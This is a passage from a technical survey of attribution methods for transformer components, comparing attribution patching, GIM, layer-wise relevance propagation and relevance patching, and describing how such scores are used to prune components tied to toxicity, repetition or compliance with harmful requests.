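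To test the correction, Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest true effects on each prompt and measured the average error of the heads' scores. The tasks were IOI, factual recall, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table gives the errors as percentages of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients used ten steps and required too much computation for the Llama model.

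| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
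| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |

On IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, five corrected steps remove more than four fifths of the error. In Pythia-410M the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error, and even five steps help only a little. Factual recall is the most troubling case, because nearly all the error remains and the task is closer than IOI to what people usually want to know about a model. The corrupted prompts for factual recall replace the original third token with a random word. This crude change can't fully explain the remaining error, since the Greater-Than prompts have the same kind of corruption and the correction works well on them in Llama.

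Errors of this size change which heads one would pick. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the five heads that attribution patching ranked highest included on average 46 per cent of the true top five, compared with 78 per cent on IOI.

L4H11, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, illustrates such an error. It helps with IOI by detecting that a name has occurred twice. Actually patching it changes M by 0.765, the seventh-largest effect among the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score is 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3. A single correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the head to 12th place. Attribution patching left out no other head of the true top 20, so the gradient ranking was mostly sound for this task. The correction barely changed the overall order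 of the heads in any of the models, and it helps mainly when deciding whether a particular head belongs in the circuit.

The error also depends on the type of intervention. On IOI in GPT-2, the median error over all heads was 4.9 per cent when the replacement activations came from another prompt and 13.2 per cent when the heads were set to zero. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of zeroing, which is often a larger change than a patch. In Pythia-410M, however, zeroing gave the smaller error.

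All these tests change one component at a time, whereas pruning removes many together. The Hessian of a set of components also has terms for each pair, which describe how removing one changes the effect of removing the other. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. A corrected score can therefore be accurate for each head alone but mispredict the effect of deleting fifty together.

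### Changing the backward pass

The variant AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues, changes the gradient computation. It recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after the softmax, which adds less compute than two forward passes. It also repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, to expose cancellation.

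Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes the gradient calculation in three ways. It flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that tokens with the same information no longer cancel, holds each normalisation layer's scaling factor constant, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. The halving corrects for double counting. Suppose an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient estimate is 360, because it counts the input's effect once through the query and again through the key.

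GIM improves on other gradient scores in some tests but not in others. On a benchmark of circuits for four kinds of task, it averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the less compute-intensive form of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. A higher score means that the selected circuits recover more of the model's performance. But Zhang and Wang found GIM worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of the most important single heads on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, with an error of 54.71 per cent on IOI in GPT-2. The two findings are compatible because GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together, which patching one head at a time does not measure.

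### Correcting with a few exact measurements

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to correct gradient estimates without second derivatives. They patch a small sample of components, compare the results with the gradient estimates, and use the errors to adjust the estimates for the remaining components. This works if the errors follow a pattern, which they do to some extent. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, and each component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task.

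For a single prompt, the researchers made 256 real patches in each layer they tested. They used some of these on a sample that covered small and large estimates alike, then added the sample's median error to every estimate they had not checked. The remaining patches went to the components with the largest estimates. On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent. The sample has to be representative, because taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates gave a worse result than no correction in eight of nine settings.

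This improves the estimates more than their ranking, because adding the same amount to every unchecked estimate can change their order only if they are ranked by absolute size. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain may be slight for someone who only wants a list of components to remove.

To improve scores averaged over many prompts, the researchers estimated each head's typical error on a set of calibration prompts and used it to correct the head's average score on new ones. On factual recall, where the Hessian correction had helped little, this reduced the error of the average scores by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models with seven and eight billion weights. In the cases where the correction helps, the calibration saves more computation than it uses only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

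On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was how they chose which heads to measure. On each calibration prompt, they patched the heads with the largest gradient estimates. If a head scored high on only a few prompts, they measured its error on just those prompts and then applied the result to all the others.

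## Scoring by relevance propagation

A gradient score estimates how a change to a component would affect the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, instead divides the output's current value among the components that produced it. The two methods often give the same score. They differ only in certain kinds of layer, which are common in transformers.

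### Dividing the output

The researcher picks an output value to explain, such as a logit or the difference between two logits, and treats it as the relevance of the output. Each unit then passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Let *i* stand for an input and *j* for a unit it feeds into (the reverse of the notation for Wanda above). The input contributes its activation times the weight, a(i) · w(i,j), and z(j) is the sum of all such contributions. The share that *j* passes to *i* is

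R(i←j) = a(i) · w(i,j) / z(j) · R(j).

An input usually feeds several units, and its relevance R(i) is the sum of the shares it gets from them.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two neurons that use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Let

- h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) = 4
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

The output's relevance is 5. The neurons h₁ and h₂ contributed 8 and −3 to it, so those are their relevances. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contributed 6 and −2 to h₁, so they receive 12 and −4 from it. They contributed 2 and 1 to h₂, so they receive −2 and −1. Adding these gives x₁ a relevance of 10 and x₂ a relevance of −5.

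The relevances add up to 5 at every stage on the way back, a property called conservation. A single score can still exceed 5 if another is negative.

The formula is undefined when contributions cancel and z(j) is zero. Hatefi and colleagues therefore use the epsilon rule, which replaces the denominator with z(j) + ε · sign(z(j)), counting the sign of zero as positive. Their ε is typically 0.000001, too small to matter except when z(j) is almost zero. A larger ε absorbs relevance, and half of R(j) is lost when ε equals the magnitude of z(j). This can usefully damp units whose inputs nearly cancel, but relevance is then only roughly conserved. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for sparser and less noisy scores.

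### Scores for neurons, weights and heads

A neuron's score is simply its relevance. For a single weight, Hatefi and colleagues take the share that flows through it, R(i←j), which can also be written as

w(i,j) · a(i) · R(j)/z(j).

This has the same form as gradient times weight, with R(j)/z(j) in place of the slope. In the example, the weight of 3 that links x₁ to h₁ gets a relevance of 12.

Setting that weight to zero makes h₁ = ReLU(−2) = 0 and lowers the output from 5 to −3, so the true effect is 8, not 12. The ReLU keeps h₁ from falling below zero, so part of the lost input has no effect on the output. Even a score that conserves relevance perfectly can therefore give the wrong effect for removing a weight.

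LXT, a software library for LRP, makes it unnecessary to code the division unit by unit. It puts its own rules into the backward pass of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, so that the pass returns relevance instead of gradients. One forward and one backward pass then give a value for every neuron. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* applies this to TinyLlama, using a prompt about five cats and three dogs that ends "My cats love to play with my". The model predicts "dogs". In the early layers, some of the relevance is at the earlier words "cats" and "dogs", but in later layers almost all of it is at the final word, where the model forms its prediction. The marker that opens the text has negative relevance in later layers, which means the information stored there lowers the logit for "dogs".

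### Where LRP and the gradient agree

In the toy network, the slope of y with respect to x₁ is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, and multiplying it by x₁ gives 10, which equals the relevance of x₁. For x₂, the slope is −5 and the product is −5, which also equals its relevance. The slope of y with respect to the weight of 3 is 4, and multiplying it by the weight gives 12.

In networks made of linear and ReLU layers, the basic rule always gives a unit a relevance equal to its value times its slope. This holds at the output, where the slope is 1. If it holds for unit *j*, so that R(j) = z(j) · g(j), then *j* passes a(i) · w(i,j) · g(j) to input *i*. The shares *i* receives add up to a(i) times the sum of w(i,j) · g(j), and that sum is the slope for *i* under the chain rule. The ReLU doesn't change the result, because it multiplies by 1 or 0 in both calculations. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) therefore class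 the basic rule as a gradient method in *When Explanations Lie*.

Biases, the constant terms that many layers add, are an exception. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) states the equality only for ReLU networks without biases. If z(j) includes the bias, the scores still match gradient times input, but some of the relevance goes to the bias, so the inputs' total no longer equals the output. If z(j) leaves the bias out, that share goes to the inputs instead, so their total equals the output again, but the scores no longer match gradient times input.

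### Rules for a transformer

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons why gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers. The usual LRP rules leave the forward pass unchanged but treat some quantity in such layers as a constant during the backward pass, so that the rest is linear.

For normalisation, the constant is the number the layer divides by. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the layer divides it by its length, 5, and the output is the first entry of the result, 0.6. Gradient times input gives 0.384 for the first entry and −0.384 for the second. These scores always add up to zero, because making the whole stream longer or shorter doesn't change the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". If the divisor is treated as a constant 5, the entries get 0.6 and 0, which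 add up to the output.

But the rule can miss a real effect. Without the second entry, the stream's length would be only 3, and the output would rise from 0.6 to 1. The second entry therefore lowers the output by 0.4, and the gradient's score of −0.384 is much closer to this than the frozen rule's 0. In a stream with thousands of entries, most components barely affect the length, so the error is small. It should be larger for the few entries that Sun and colleagues found to be about 100 times the size of the rest.

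LRP's rule for smooth activation functions relies on writing them as the input times a factor. SiLU, the function in Llama's MLPs, is x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1, and GPT-2's GELU has the same form. LRP treats this factor as a constant, so a neuron has the same relevance before and after the function. Gradient times input can differ between the two points. SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, near x = −1.28. Gradient times input is then zero before the function, although the neuron's output is −0.28 and later layers may use it.

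Multiplicative gates make gradient times input double count. In a Llama model, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, say 3 from the gate and 4 from the up projection, and gradient times input credits each with the full 12. LRP's half rule credits each with 6. GIM, the modified gradient method of Edin and colleagues, corrects the double counting by halving as well, and it also freezes the normalisation factor, so gradient methods and LRP overlap.

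An attention head also multiplies two quantities that depend on the residual stream, because it weights each earlier token's value vector by the share of attention the token receives. Ali and colleagues' rule treats the attention weights as constants, which makes the head's output linear in the values. All the relevance then goes to the values and none to the queries and keys.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues argue in *AttnLRP* (2024) that the standard rules do not suit softmax, matrix products or normalisation. Their method, AttnLRP, keeps the attention weights in play. As You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write it out, half of the relevance at a head's output goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The latter half then passes through the softmax by

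R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σ R(Aₖ)),

where sᵢ is the raw attention score of token *i*, Aᵢ its attention weight, and the sum runs over all tokens. What arrives at the raw scores is divided equally between queries and keys.

The softmax formula comes from a first-order Taylor approximation and equals gradient times input for that step, so it has the same trouble with a saturated softmax. Suppose a head's raw scores for two tokens are 6 and 0, and only the first token matters to the output. The first token's attention weight is 0.998, but only about 1.5 per cent of that weight's relevance reaches the raw score. The rest goes to the constant term of the approximation, which isn't a component anyone can prune.

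Hatefi and colleagues use AttnLRP for attention. They need a rule like this because they also prune the query and key matrices. With frozen attention weights, every weight in those matrices would have a score of zero, so they could not rank them.

### What this means for OPT

Hatefi and colleagues looked for the IOI circuit and for toxic components in OPT models, which use ReLU and have no gates, so two of the four rules make no difference there. Any advantage of LRP over gradient times weight on OPT must come from normalisation and attention, and marginally from biases. For the last MLP, it can come only from the final normalisation layer, because only that layer and a linear matrix lie between the MLP and the logits.

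A comparison on OPT thus tests only a small part of the difference between the two methods, and the result may not hold for Llama models, where SiLU and the gates add further differences in every layer. The choice of gradient score also matters, because the raw gradient, which is not multiplied by the weight or activation, differs from LRP even in a purely linear network.

### Relevance patching

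LRP as described so far compares a component with its absence. Relevance patching, or RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, compares it with its value on another prompt. Relevance can always be written as an activation times a coefficient, R(i) = a(i) · ρ(i), and RelP puts this coefficient where attribution patching has the gradient:

score = (a′ − a) · ρ,

where a′ is the activation on the other prompt. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, describe it as taking an ordinary gradient in a replacement model, which has the same activations as the original on the prompt in question but linear stand-ins for the nonlinear steps.

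Freezing the normalisation factor helps with the large patches for which gradient estimates are inaccurate, such as replacing the whole stream with a perpendicular vector of the same length. Because the length stays the same, the divisor is constant and the frozen estimate is exact for that layer.

To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of IOI prompts from three sentence templates. The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names and kept everything else the same. They used attribution patching and RelP to score the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models, then computed the correlation of each method's scores with those from activation patching. In the table, AtP stands for attribution patching.

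| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Stream, AtP | Stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
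| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

The often-quoted gap between RelP and attribution patching, 0.956 against 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, is the largest in the table. The gap is small for the MLP outputs of Gemma2-2B and mostly small for attention outputs, where attribution patching is slightly ahead on GPT-2 Small. On this evidence, someone who only wants to find attention heads in a small model would gain little from RelP.

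Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights in any of the models, and they used the half rule only for the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, which have gates. So in the GPT-2 models, the whole improvement comes from freezing the normalisation factor and the GELU factor. The lack of a special attention rule may also be why the attention outputs improved least, and they suggest that choosing rules more carefully could improve those results.

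A correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were double the true effect, and a bad estimate for a single component with a large effect can make it very low. Nanda had already found that attribution patching misjudges the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, which acts as a kind of extension of the word vectors. RelP estimates this layer's effect almost correctly, and that alone may account for much of the rise in correlation from 0.195 to 0.992.

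RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, with correlations between 0.549 and 0.622. It is still better than attribution patching on that model, but a researcher would need to check the top components by real patching before relying on its ranking. IOI prompts also have a known one-token answer and a natural partner prompt, while toxic text has neither, and the experimenters say RelP has not yet been tested on free-form generation. Arora and colleagues offer a version for unpaired texts, which multiplies the coefficient by the activation. With paired prompts, their neuron circuits were better in almost all settings than those from integrated gradients with ten backward passes.

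### Conserved but not correct

You et al. use a product of three inputs to show that conservation doesn't determine how relevance should be divided among them. Let y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. Suppose relevance is split equally between the two factors at each multiplication. If the network computes x₁ · x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, the inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₂ · x₃ first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both sets sum to 24, and the two networks compute the same function. Setting any one input to zero reduces y by the full 24, so neither set matches the effect of removing an input.

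They then trained a small attention network without softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Without the softmax, multiplying queries, keys and values in either order gives the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and neither set correlated much with the effects of removing single pixels (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for the two orders, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects, so a method can be unaffected by the order of multiplication and still be inaccurate. In a real transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so the experiment gives reason for caution about the halving rule but is not a good measure of its error in language models.

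The choice between freezing attention weights and propagating through them also affects accuracy. You et al. compared the two on BERT, a 12-layer Google model, which they trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They masked one word at a time and correlated the change in the logit with the word's relevance. On single sentences, the correlation was 0.52 with frozen attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early layers.

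Another test on the same models removed words cumulatively, in order of their scores. AttnLRP did slightly better on the sentences, and frozen attention did slightly better on the longer reviews. In both tests the rules scored words, and a rule that ranks words well might still rank heads or neurons badly.

Freezing attention weights has a drawback for locating components that doesn't show up in word scores. In the IOI circuit, some heads affect the output by changing later heads' queries, which steers those heads' attention away from the repeated name. With attention weights frozen, no relevance flows back along that route, so these heads should score far too low even though the task suffers without them. The same applies to any MLP neuron that works by determining where a later head attends. Arora and colleagues froze attention, but RelP's experiments on IOI did not, so the RelP results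 there don't test for this problem.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues argue in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that existing rules also ignore the part of a transformer that encodes each token's position. The rules therefore lose the relevance that belongs to position, and conservation fails.

All these cases depend on someone's choice of rules. The name LRP covers many combinations of rules, so two papers that use it may have computed different things. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside attention blocks. Scores for MLP neurons from such code would lack the rule for activation functions, which RelP used in all eight models. Gradient scores require fewer such choices, though one still has to choose what to multiply the gradient by.

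### Do some rules ignore the later layers?

An older dispute over image classifiers casts doubt on whether some relevance scores depend on the model's output at all. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, from the last layer down, and checking whether the heatmap over the image changes. The replacement changes the network's decisions, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot explain them. The plain gradient passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed completely. Heatmaps from gradient times input still looked similar to the eye, but their signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

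Sixt and colleagues extended the check to LRP and found that several of its rules failed. They proved why for the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative numbers, and after many such multiplications the result tends to depend little on the starting relevances. Suppose each layer has two units, and the first unit above gives 80 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below, while the second unit above gives it 40 per cent. After one layer, the first unit has 80 or 40 per cent of the relevance, depending on which unit the relevance came from. After five layers, it has 67 or 66 per cent.

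On VGG-16, an image classifier, the z⁺ rule produced nearly the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture of both animals. Rules that include negative contributions but give more weight to positive ones also converged at their usual settings. The basic rule did not, as expected if it is equivalent to gradient times input.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP, which some of them had helped to invent, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They object that the check gives high scores to noisy heatmaps, because it measures how dissimilar the heatmaps are before and after randomisation, and two maps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the check unfairly favours them.

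They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make it relevant. Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights because they are large. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomising a single layer may barely alter the output. A transformer's residual stream is such a connection, so the check would have the same weakness there.

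Binder and colleagues then covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Several LRP variants, and even Guided Backpropagation, did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that do.

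The reply is convincing about the ranking, but it does not remove the problem with the z⁺ rule, because the cat and spaniel example involves no randomisation. A heatmap of generally important regions can do well in tests that blur the picture and still fail to distinguish one class from another. That is a serious defect for anyone trying to separate the components of one behaviour from those of another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that the maps these methods produce represent the information a network uses and are not scores of the inputs.

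The epsilon rule of Hatefi and colleagues and the basic rule in RelP both keep negative contributions, so the proof does not apply to them. The gamma rule, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list as an option for linear layers, needs more care because it boosts positive contributions by an adjustable amount and approaches z⁺ as that amount increases.

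## Choosing texts, contrasting scores and removing components

Every score except magnitude describes a component's role on particular texts. To use such scores to remove toxicity from a model, a researcher has to choose the texts, which components to rank against each other, and how many to remove. Hatefi and colleagues make these choices as follows.

1. Collect texts on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and a second set of general texts.
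2. Score every component on every text and average its scores over each set.
3. Subtract the behaviour average from the general average.
4. Sort the components by this difference, lowest first.
5. Set the first *q* components to zero.
6. Measure how strongly the edited model still shows the behaviour, and its perplexity on ordinary text.

The contrastive score of component *k* is therefore

D(k) = R(k) on general texts − R(k) on behaviour texts,

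where R(k) is the component's average score. The lowest values belong to components that matter more on the behaviour texts than on the general ones. Subtracting in this order lets the same code serve for compression, which also removes the lowest scores first.

The subtraction in the third step makes the removal target a particular behaviour. Without that step, the procedure is an older compression method. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) scored the units of image classifiers with LRP, removed the least relevant ones, retrained the network if necessary and repeated the cycle.

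### Collecting the texts

The behaviour texts have to make the particular model misbehave. For toxicity, Hatefi and colleagues gave an OPT model prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 using Perspective API, a rating service from Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw, and kept 93 prompts whose replies scored at least 0.9. For repetition, they asked ChatGPT to write prompts and kept 53 on which the model repeated itself. They measured repetition by dividing the number of different tokens in a reply by the total number, with a cut-off of 0.5. A 20-token reply that cycles through five tokens, for example, scores 0.25. The general set was 128 random texts from C4, the web collection also used for compression.

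Such prompts don't always work on another model. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), an earlier attempt to prune toxicity out of OPT and other models, used the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" to draw toxic replies. A Llama 2 model gave toxic replies to it less than 1 per cent of the time, so the researchers had to find a different opening.

The contrast reflects every difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to the behaviour. More than half of the repetition prompts repeat a word ("Stop, stop, stop") or ask for repetition ("Repeat this:"), which ordinary web pages seldom do. A neuron that detects a repeated word in the prompt can therefore get a very low contrastive score even if it doesn't make the model loop. Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on texts that isolate the behaviour, and they leave how to build such sets to future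 work.

Eswar and colleagues use 64 matched pairs from a dataset called CAST, in which each harmful request has a harmless partner with a similar meaning. Whatever the two requests share, such as topic and grammar, largely cancels when their scores are subtracted. They argue that scores from unpaired harmful prompts would mostly identify neurons that process the prompt, not those that determine whether the model refuses it.

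The general texts, by contrast, are used to protect what the model should keep, and they can protect only the skills they exercise. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared several sets of texts for compressing Llama-3.1-8B by 60 per cent. With SparseGPT, the model's average test score ranged from 39.99 with C4 to 58.78 with a balanced mix of texts. With Wanda, the range was only 34.01 to 38.45, but on Qwen2.5-7B the same two sets differed by 13.93 points even with Wanda. C4 is therefore probably a poor stand-in for everything a model can do. Removing a few hundred components should do far less damage than compressing a model by 60 per cent, but skills that the texts don't exercise are still unprotected. When Eswar and colleagues protected rows needed for Wikipedia text, their edits against hate and crime still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics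 by between 22 and 34 points.

### What the subtraction can get wrong

A component that matters equally on both sets has a contrastive score of zero and stays in the model. This works only if the two sets of scores are on the same scale. LRP scores add up, at least roughly, to the output they explain, so texts with larger logits produce larger scores. If every component scored twice as high on the behaviour texts as on the general ones, none would be specific to the behaviour. But D(k) would equal −R(k), where R(k) is measured on the general texts, and the procedure would remove the components that matter most for ordinary text. Dividing each set's scores by their overall size before subtracting would prevent this.

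A component with a low contrastive score can also be important for ordinary text. A component that scores 10 on general texts and 12 on behaviour texts has a contrastive score of −2. It is removed before a component that scores 0 and 1, whose contrastive score is −1, although removing the first would probably do much more harm. Hatefi and colleagues want to remove components that are relevant to the behaviour but minimally relevant to general tasks, and subtracting the scores only approximates that aim.

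### Scoring a decision instead of a text

Eswar and colleagues change the procedure in ways that deal with both problems. They also choose a more specific output to explain. A toxic reply consists of many tokens, and it is not obvious which of their logits a gradient or LRP score should start from. The choice between refusing and complying usually shows in the first word, so they compare two sets of possible next tokens at the end of the prompt:

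m = average logit of refusal tokens − average logit of compliance tokens.

The refusal tokens begin phrases such as "I must decline", and the compliance tokens begin phrases such as "Sure". Each set comes from a list of at most 40 phrases. The formula above follows the paper's algorithm, which uses the average logit in each set, but elsewhere the paper defines the margin with the highest logit in each set. The two versions can produce different scores because the average depends on every token in a set rather than just the one with the highest logit.

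The unwanted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, and the components are rows of weight matrices. For every prompt, LRP or integrated gradients gives each row a signed score for its contribution to *m*. A negative score means that the row pushes the model towards complying. The researchers keep only this negative part, reverse its sign, and average it separately over the harmful and the harmless prompts. They then convert each average to a percentile rank among the rows of the same layer, from 0 to 1, and subtract:

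C(i) = rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts.

The order is the reverse of Hatefi and colleagues', so here the rows with the highest values go first. Ranks remove the problem of scale, because doubling all the scores leaves them unchanged. To protect ordinary text, the final score includes a penalty:

S(i) = C(i) − λ · rank of the row's importance for predicting Wikipedia text.

Suppose one row has ranks of 0.95 and 0.30, so that C is 0.65, and a second has ranks of 0.80 and 0.30, so that C is 0.50. Ranked by C alone, the first row would be removed first. But if the first row's importance for ordinary text ranks at 0.9 and the second's at 0.2, then with λ = 0.5 their final scores are 0.20 and 0.40, and the second row would be removed first.

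With 2 per cent of rows set to zero in Llama-3.1-8B to make it refuse hateful requests, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and raised the refusal rate from 70 to 81 per cent. Eswar and colleagues state that perplexity collapses without the penalty, but none of the six values of λ in their search was zero. With only 0.5 per cent of rows removed, perplexity was 13 even at λ = 0.3, so removing fewer rows can have some of the same effect as a stronger penalty.

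They tried 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows removed. For each kind of harm, they chose the combination with the highest refusal rate among those where the model refused at most 10 per cent of harmless requests and had a perplexity of at most 100, a loose limit for a model that starts near 10. By their definitions, they maximised the refusal rate on the test prompts, so the reported rates are probably somewhat optimistic, even though neighbouring settings gave similar ones.

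A margin of this kind works with gradients and LRP, which trace an output back through the model, but not with magnitude or Wanda, which don't. The behaviour must also depend on a few known tokens. Repetition might qualify, because one could compare the logit of the token that continues the loop with that of the best alternative. Toxicity is harder to reduce to two lists of tokens, since an insult can begin with almost any word.

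### Neurons or weights

Removing a neuron removes all its weights. In the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million weights, the first layers of the MLPs (fc1) contain 36,864 neurons, each with 768 incoming weights. Hatefi and colleagues removed 100 of these neurons, or 76,800 weights, to reduce toxicity. To reduce repetition, they recommend removing individual weights, and they needed to remove only about 7,000.

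Scoring individual weights can separate contributions that a neuron's score adds together. With LRP, a neuron's relevance is the sum of its incoming weights' relevances. If half of those weights contribute 5 in total and the rest −5, the neuron scores zero and stays in the model, though its weights may lie at opposite ends of the ranking. Removing individual weights then makes it possible to take out just the half that promotes the behaviour.

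Single weights are also easier than neurons to pick by accident. The fc1 layers have about 28 million weights, and the procedure selects the most extreme 7,000 using 53 behaviour prompts. With so many candidates, some will have extreme averages by chance. Averaging over more texts reduces this risk, and so does scoring neurons, because there are fewer of them and each score sums many contributions. Zeroed neurons can also be deleted, which makes the model slightly smaller and faster, while scattered zeros in a matrix usually bring no such gain on ordinary hardware.

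Researchers don't have to choose the size of the components in advance. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* describes a method that learns which parts to mask at several levels together, from whole blocks down to single neurons, with a separate penalty at each level to encourage small circuits. Unlike one-pass scores, the method requires an optimisation for each task.

### Ranking within a row or across the model

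For compression, Hatefi and colleagues follow Wanda's usual practice and remove the same share of weights from every row. For the IOI circuit in the small OPT model, they compared this with a single ranking of all weights in the layers concerned. Wanda did best when weights competed only within their row, while LRP and gradient scores did best with the single ranking. (To save time they sorted the scores in portions, so the number of weights removed could differ slightly from the target.)

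A Wanda score estimates how far removing a weight would move one output of its matrix. Scores are comparable within a row, where all the weights feed the same output, but not across layers, because a movement of 2 may be large in one layer and negligible in another. LRP and gradient scores all refer to the model's final output, so comparing them across layers makes more sense.

The scores also favour different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues found that LRP and integrated gradients scored early and middle layers highest, while magnitude and Wanda scores rose towards the later layers. Ranking rows from all layers together by Wanda score would therefore tend to remove rows from the early layers, which LRP and integrated gradients rate as important. The percentile ranks in the margin procedure are a compromise that puts every layer on the same scale but can still lead to more rows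 being removed from one layer than from another.

Removing an equal share of weights from every row suits compression better than removing a behaviour. If a few dozen neurons cause the repetition, most of the removed weights will belong to neurons that have nothing to do with it. The smallest possible cut, one weight from each of the 36,864 rows in the fc1 layers, is also more than five times the 7,000 weights that LRP needed. Hatefi and colleagues nevertheless ranked Wanda's scores within rows when they pruned weights to reduce repetition. Ranking within rows suits Wanda's score, but it puts Wanda at a disadvantage in a task that calls for a small, concentrated cut.

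### Signed or absolute scores

For compression, Hatefi and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of their scores, because the model uses any component with a strong effect in either direction. To remove a behaviour, they rank components by the signed difference between scores. Suppose a neuron suppresses toxic output and scores −1 on toxic texts and 0 on general texts. Its signed difference, general minus toxic, is 0 − (−1) = 1, so it stays. Taking absolute values first would give 0 − 1 = −1 and make the neuron a candidate for removal. Wanda always carries this risk because its scores are never negative.

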